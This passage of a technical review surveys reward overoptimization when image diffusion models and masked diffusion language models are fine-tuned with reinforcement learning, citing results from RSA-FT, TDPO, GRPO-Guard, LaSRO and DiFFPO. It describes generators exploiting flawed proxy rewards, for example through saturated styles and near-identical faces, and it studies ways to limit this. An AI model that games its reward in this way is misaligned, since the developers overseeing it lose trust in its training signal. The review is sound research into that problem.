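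The team also trained SD3.5-M on preference pairs for text rendering. At a guidance scale of 4.5, FlowDPO raised text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.70, but GenEval fell from 0.63 to 0.46 and HPSv3 from 8.68 to 6.83. With a KL penalty at the same scale, text accuracy reached 0.92 and both other scores stayed within 2% of their starting values. At a scale of 2, FlowDPO raised HPSv3 from 5.38 to 7.18, although GenEval still fell slightly. The same trained weights can therefore score higher or lower than the original model on HPSv3, depending on the guidance scale.

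Han and colleagues did not measure how far the real pictures had moved from any surface, so drift is only a plausible explanation for these declines. If drift is the cause, it would probably make the peak earlier and lower, which would change the formula's coefficients, but nothing in the results suggests a different formula.

### Reward gradients and sampled rewards

Because a denoising generator's outputs are continuous, developers can train it directly on the gradient of the reward. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) compares the resulting failures to adversarial attacks, in which tiny changes to a picture fool a classifier but hardly affect how it looks to people.

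Sampling would rarely find such changes. A 512 × 512 colour picture consists of 786,432 numbers, and a random nudge to all of them typically has only about 1/887 of its length along any particular direction, including the one that raises the reward fastest. The gradient gives that direction immediately. Policy-gradient RL can also find it by averaging over many samples, but much more slowly. Both methods change the picture only through the generator's weights, so neither can change each pixel freely.

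*Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* compares the two approaches by training the same generator, Stable Diffusion v1.4, with AlignProp, which uses reward gradients, and with DDPO, which uses policy gradients. It plots a held-out score against the training reward, so differences in speed don't affect the comparison. The paper describes RL methods as less prone to overoptimization, though they need more samples. The difference is one of degree, because at an aesthetic score of about 7 both methods produced pictures with saturated styles, backgrounds and sunlight.

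A method's settings can matter as much as its type. DDPO learned faster with 100 updates per round of sampling than with 2, but it also overoptimized more at the same training reward. Comparing one reward-gradient run with one policy-gradient run therefore can't separate the effect of the gradient from the effect of such settings.

The two approaches are more similar in theory than their results suggest. *Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows that many methods of both kinds train the network toward the reference model's prediction plus a correction that points toward higher expected reward. Most reward-gradient methods estimate this correction from a rough guess of the finished picture. Their estimates vary little but are badly biased at the noisy early steps, when the guess is blurry. Policy-gradient methods use the scores of finished pictures, which avoids this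 bias but gives noisier estimates at the late steps.

With perfect estimates and the same KL penalty, both approaches would reach the same distribution and therefore the same gold reward. In practice, large estimation errors could change even the form of the curve. PPO's curve in language models differed from the parabola that ideal RL gives in a simple example. If the exponent γ depends on the optimizer, it could be different for reward-gradient training, but no one appears to have measured gold reward against KL for that method.

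Reward-gradient methods also differ in how they carry the gradient back through the denoising process. A gradient that travels back through the whole process is multiplied by another matrix at every step. If each multiplication enlarged it by 20%, it would be about 165 times larger after 28 steps. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*, avoid this by generating the picture without gradients and then rerunning only selected steps with them, so the gradient passes through at most one of these matrices. Their three versions beat earlier reward-gradient methods on most preference, quality and composition scores. Since early steps mostly set the layout and late steps the texture, the choice of steps could affect which flaws appear first.

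### Training on a flattened reward

Kim and Sim call a reward sharp if a tiny change to the picture can lower its score a lot. They measure sharpness as the difference between a picture's score and the lowest score within a small distance of it, which they estimate by taking one step against the gradient. While they trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 on HPSv2, sharpness correlated at −0.802 with PickScore and −0.669 with ImageReward. But these measurements come from one training run, and any two quantities that change steadily during a run will be correlated, so the correlations don't show that sharpness causes PickScore and ImageReward to fall.

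Their intervention, RSA-FT, is better evidence. It scores a slightly worsened version of each picture, so the generator gains little from a high score that a tiny change would destroy. Before calculating each update, it also shifts the generator's weights slightly in a direction that lowers the reward. RSA-FT does not require retraining the reward model. The table shows results for four reward-gradient methods on Stable Diffusion v1.5.

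| Method | HPSv2.1 (proxy), usual training | HPSv2.1, with RSA-FT | PickScore (held-out), usual training | PickScore, with RSA-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 | 28.28 | 20.67 | 20.91 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 32.02 | 20.21 | 21.53 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 35.81 | 21.96 | 22.13 |
| DRTune | 34.93 | 35.57 | 21.91 | 21.92 |

The original generator scored 23.57 on HPSv2.1 and 20.55 on PickScore. RSA-FT raised both the proxy reward and the held-out score in every case, so it didn't work just by weakening the optimization. Without RSA-FT, only AlignProp pushed PickScore below its starting value. AlignProp also gained very little proxy reward compared with ReFL, which suggests that its training was unstable. Part of RSA-FT's large benefit for AlignProp may therefore come from steadier training and be unrelated to adversarial changes.

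With ReFL, RSA-FT also reduced the Fréchet distance to the original generator's pictures from 76 to 49, so plain ReFL may have made many changes that did not increase the reward. But with DRTune, the distance rose slightly, from 89 to 93. PickScore could also miss the same flaws as HPSv2. The team asked 17 people to compare pictures, but describes that study as too small for firm conclusions.

If the benefit is real, RSA-FT would change the coefficients by making the same reward model harder to exploit. A token-by-token generator such as Janus-Pro can't use ordinary reward gradients directly, so the denoising architecture matters here mainly because it allows an optimizer that does.

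### One reward for many steps

Most RL methods for denoising generators score only the finished picture, so every step in producing it gets the same reward. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* argues that ignoring the order of the steps encourages overfitting to the final score. Its method, TDPO, trains a second network, the critic, to predict the final reward from each noisy picture. Each step's reward is the final reward minus the critic's prediction.

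Language models can also receive a single reward at the end, and one may choose 300 tokens before it is scored, while an image generator may take only 50 steps. Subtracting a reward prediction based on the current state is a standard way to reduce noise in policy-gradient RL. This doesn't change the average direction of an exact update, so TDPO still optimizes the same objective. If TDPO overoptimizes less, the likely reasons are less noisy updates and a different update schedule.

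The TDPO team trained generators on the aesthetic score, HPSv2 and PickScore, and evaluated them on ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2, respectively. In all three cases, TDPO kept the held-out score higher than DDPO or AlignProp did at the same training reward. Its advantage also held for animals that weren't in the training prompts. TDPO made 100 updates per round, as many as the faster version of DDPO, so frequent updates don't always lead to more overoptimization.

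The team also suspected primacy bias, the tendency of RL systems to overfit their earliest experience. To test this, they periodically reset some of the critic's neurons to random starting values. Resetting active neurons reduced overoptimization, while resetting inactive ones made it worse, as did resetting all neurons, though to a lesser degree. The team had expected inactive neurons to be harmful, as earlier RL research had found, but these neurons seemed to limit overoptimization.

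TDPO-R, the version that resets active neurons, also kept ImageReward higher than a KL penalty did when the training reward was the aesthetic score. This is limited evidence for a general advantage, since the result could depend on the strength of the penalty. The finding also concerns the critic, so it can't explain overoptimization in GRPO, which has no critic. PPO for language models usually has one, so primacy bias could affect text as well.

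### Clipping across noise levels

The limit on updates in PPO and GRPO also works poorly in flow-matching models. It applies to the ratio of each denoising step's new probability to its old one, and *GRPO-Guard* attributes the problem to the steps being Gaussian. If K is the KL divergence from the old generator to the updated one for a single step, the logarithm of the ratio has a mean of −K and a variance of 2K.

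The ratio is above 1 for about 46% of samples when K is 0.02, but for only 2% when K is 8, where good outputs almost never reach the upper limit. K can be much larger for a denoising step than for a token, because a denoising step changes every number in a picture at once, while a token is a single choice. The architecture could therefore weaken a safeguard designed for text.

The training code may worsen the downward shift in the ratios by averaging log probabilities over the numbers in a picture instead of adding them. This would produce the pattern in *GRPO-Guard*, which reports an average ratio below 1 and ratios typically within 0.001 of 1. With exact probabilities, the average is always exactly 1, for text as well as pictures, because a few high ratios balance the many low ones, and ratios this close to 1 would show almost no visible shift.

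The limit also worked unevenly across noise levels. In the original method, low ratios reached it only at the final step, and high ratios never did. Training gradients varied about 20-fold in size between steps and were largest at low noise. GRPO-Guard recentres the ratios, puts them on a common scale and reweights the steps, which reduced this variation to about 2.5-fold.

The table shows how much the repair helped. The gold score is the average of HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, each divided by the original generator's score, so the original generator scores 1.

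| Generator | Training reward | Proxy, before repair | Proxy, after repair | Gold, before repair | Gold, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M | GenEval | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SD3.5-M | Text rendering | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| SD3.5-M | PickScore | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev | GenEval | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX.1-dev | Text rendering | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

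The proxy rewards are almost the same before and after the repair, so weaker optimization probably doesn't explain the improvement. But with SD3.5-M trained on GenEval, about two-thirds of the decline remained after the repair. The gold score is also a weak measure of image quality. In the PickScore run, it rose to 1.16 before the repair, even though the generator was producing nearly identical faces and distorted bodies.

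The visible damage differed between noise levels. At the noisy early steps, the generator settled on simple layouts with little beyond the main subject. At the late steps, it lost its ability to refine details and left noise in the finished picture. Token-by-token generators have no direct equivalent of this noise, but they may still follow the same curve. A faulty limit could easily move the peak earlier and change the curve's coefficients.

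### Generators with one or two steps

Jia, Nan and colleagues (2024) studied distilled generators, which learn to imitate a slower model's results in one or two large steps. In *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward*, they found that policy-gradient RL becomes harder with so few steps, though such generators might behave more simply if the number of steps caused the problems described above.

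The usual two-step sampler makes a rough picture, adds fresh noise and then makes the final picture deterministically. Only the first step has a probability that policy-gradient RL can raise or lower, so the method ignores the second. Because the sampler adds fresh noise only once, it also produces fewer different pictures to learn from when the starting noise is fixed. Each large step is very sensitive to its input, so a small change in the noise can greatly change the picture and its reward.

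Fewer steps don't make KL easier to measure either, because training the deterministic second step generally makes the path KL infinite.

The team's method, LaSRO, trains a second reward model to reproduce the first one's rankings and then uses the second model's gradient, so it also works for rewards that have no gradient. The table shows a distilled generator's average ImageReward score on prompts from a separate collection, after the generator was trained on ImageReward.

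| Version | Steps | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.609 |
| LaSRO | 1 | 0.946 |
| Original | 2 | 0.781 |
| DDPO variant | 2 | 0.830 |
| DPO variant | 2 | 0.821 |
| LaSRO | 2 | 0.998 |

LaSRO clearly optimizes the reward better, but the experiment provides little evidence about overoptimization. ImageReward was both the target and the reported score. The team chose each method's checkpoint by its Fréchet distance to a set of reference pictures, which would tend to exclude checkpoints that had severely lost realism. They also tuned every method to reduce overoptimization, so the results don't show when quality would have fallen without that tuning.

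The gradient from LaSRO's imitation of ImageReward worked better than ImageReward's own gradient, even when ImageReward scored the results. Like the rewards that quickly collapsed in the CORE video experiments, the imitation scored latents. But LaSRO kept retraining it on the generator's new outputs and used the original distillation loss to limit how far the generator drifted. Scoring latents therefore doesn't always lead to rapid collapse.

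Best-of-n sampling would better test whether the number of denoising steps changes the overoptimization curve, and a two-step generator can make many candidates quickly. Researchers could compare a distilled generator with its slower original using the same prompts, proxy reward and gold reward.

### Text written by denoising

In image generators, repeated denoising usually comes with continuous outputs. Masked diffusion language models let us study the two separately, because they denoise in repeated steps but produce discrete tokens. They also generate text, like the language models used to measure the original curves, so the two can be compared without changing the medium. If a masked model followed the same curve as an autoregressive one, repeated steps alone would be an unlikely cause of any difference seen with images.

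RL does improve these models. *DiFFPO* (Zhao, Liang and colleagues, 2025) trained masked models on maths and planning problems and outperformed d1, an earlier RL method, especially in planning. *Efficient Token-Level Policy Optimization for Masked Diffusion Models via Velocity Alignment* (Kang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) avoids calculating the probability of a whole answer. Instead, it moves the model's token predictions toward those in successful answers and away from those in failed ones. On reasoning and coding tasks, this method matched or beat methods that estimate that probability, and it needed fewer denoising steps.

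Neither study measured a fall in a separate gold reward. Both used rewards that check whether an answer is correct or a program works, so the proxy was very close to what the researchers wanted. This leaves little room for overoptimization, so steady improvement on such tasks doesn't mean masked models would resist a flawed reward model.

The experiments reveal another source of error. The d1 method estimates each token's probability from the prompt alone, ignoring the tokens the model has already filled in. Zhao and colleagues found that the gap between this estimate and the true probability grows as the model fills in more of the answer. DiFFPO narrows the gap by also using the partly finished answer from one randomly chosen step.

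The team proves that if the KL divergence from the approximate model to the real one is at most ε², the real model's average reward is at most √2 · Mε lower than the approximate model's, where M is the highest possible reward. For a reward between 0 and 1, this guarantee is useless once the divergence reaches 0.5 nats, because the bound then allows a loss of 1. Training could therefore improve the approximate model and damage the real one even with a perfect reward. The real model's proxy reward would fall too, so this would be a breakdown of training rather than overoptimization.

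DiFFPO also drops the KL penalty. One version trains the rule that decides how many tokens to fill in at once, so a KL measurement for that version would have to include changes in the sampler as well as in the network.

The closest existing evidence comes from an image experiment in *dFlowGRPO*, which shows that quality can fall in a discrete step-by-step generator but not where it peaks. To test this in text, researchers could repeat the original language-model experiment with a masked model, using a learned proxy and a separate gold model. Best-of-n would again be the easiest place to start.
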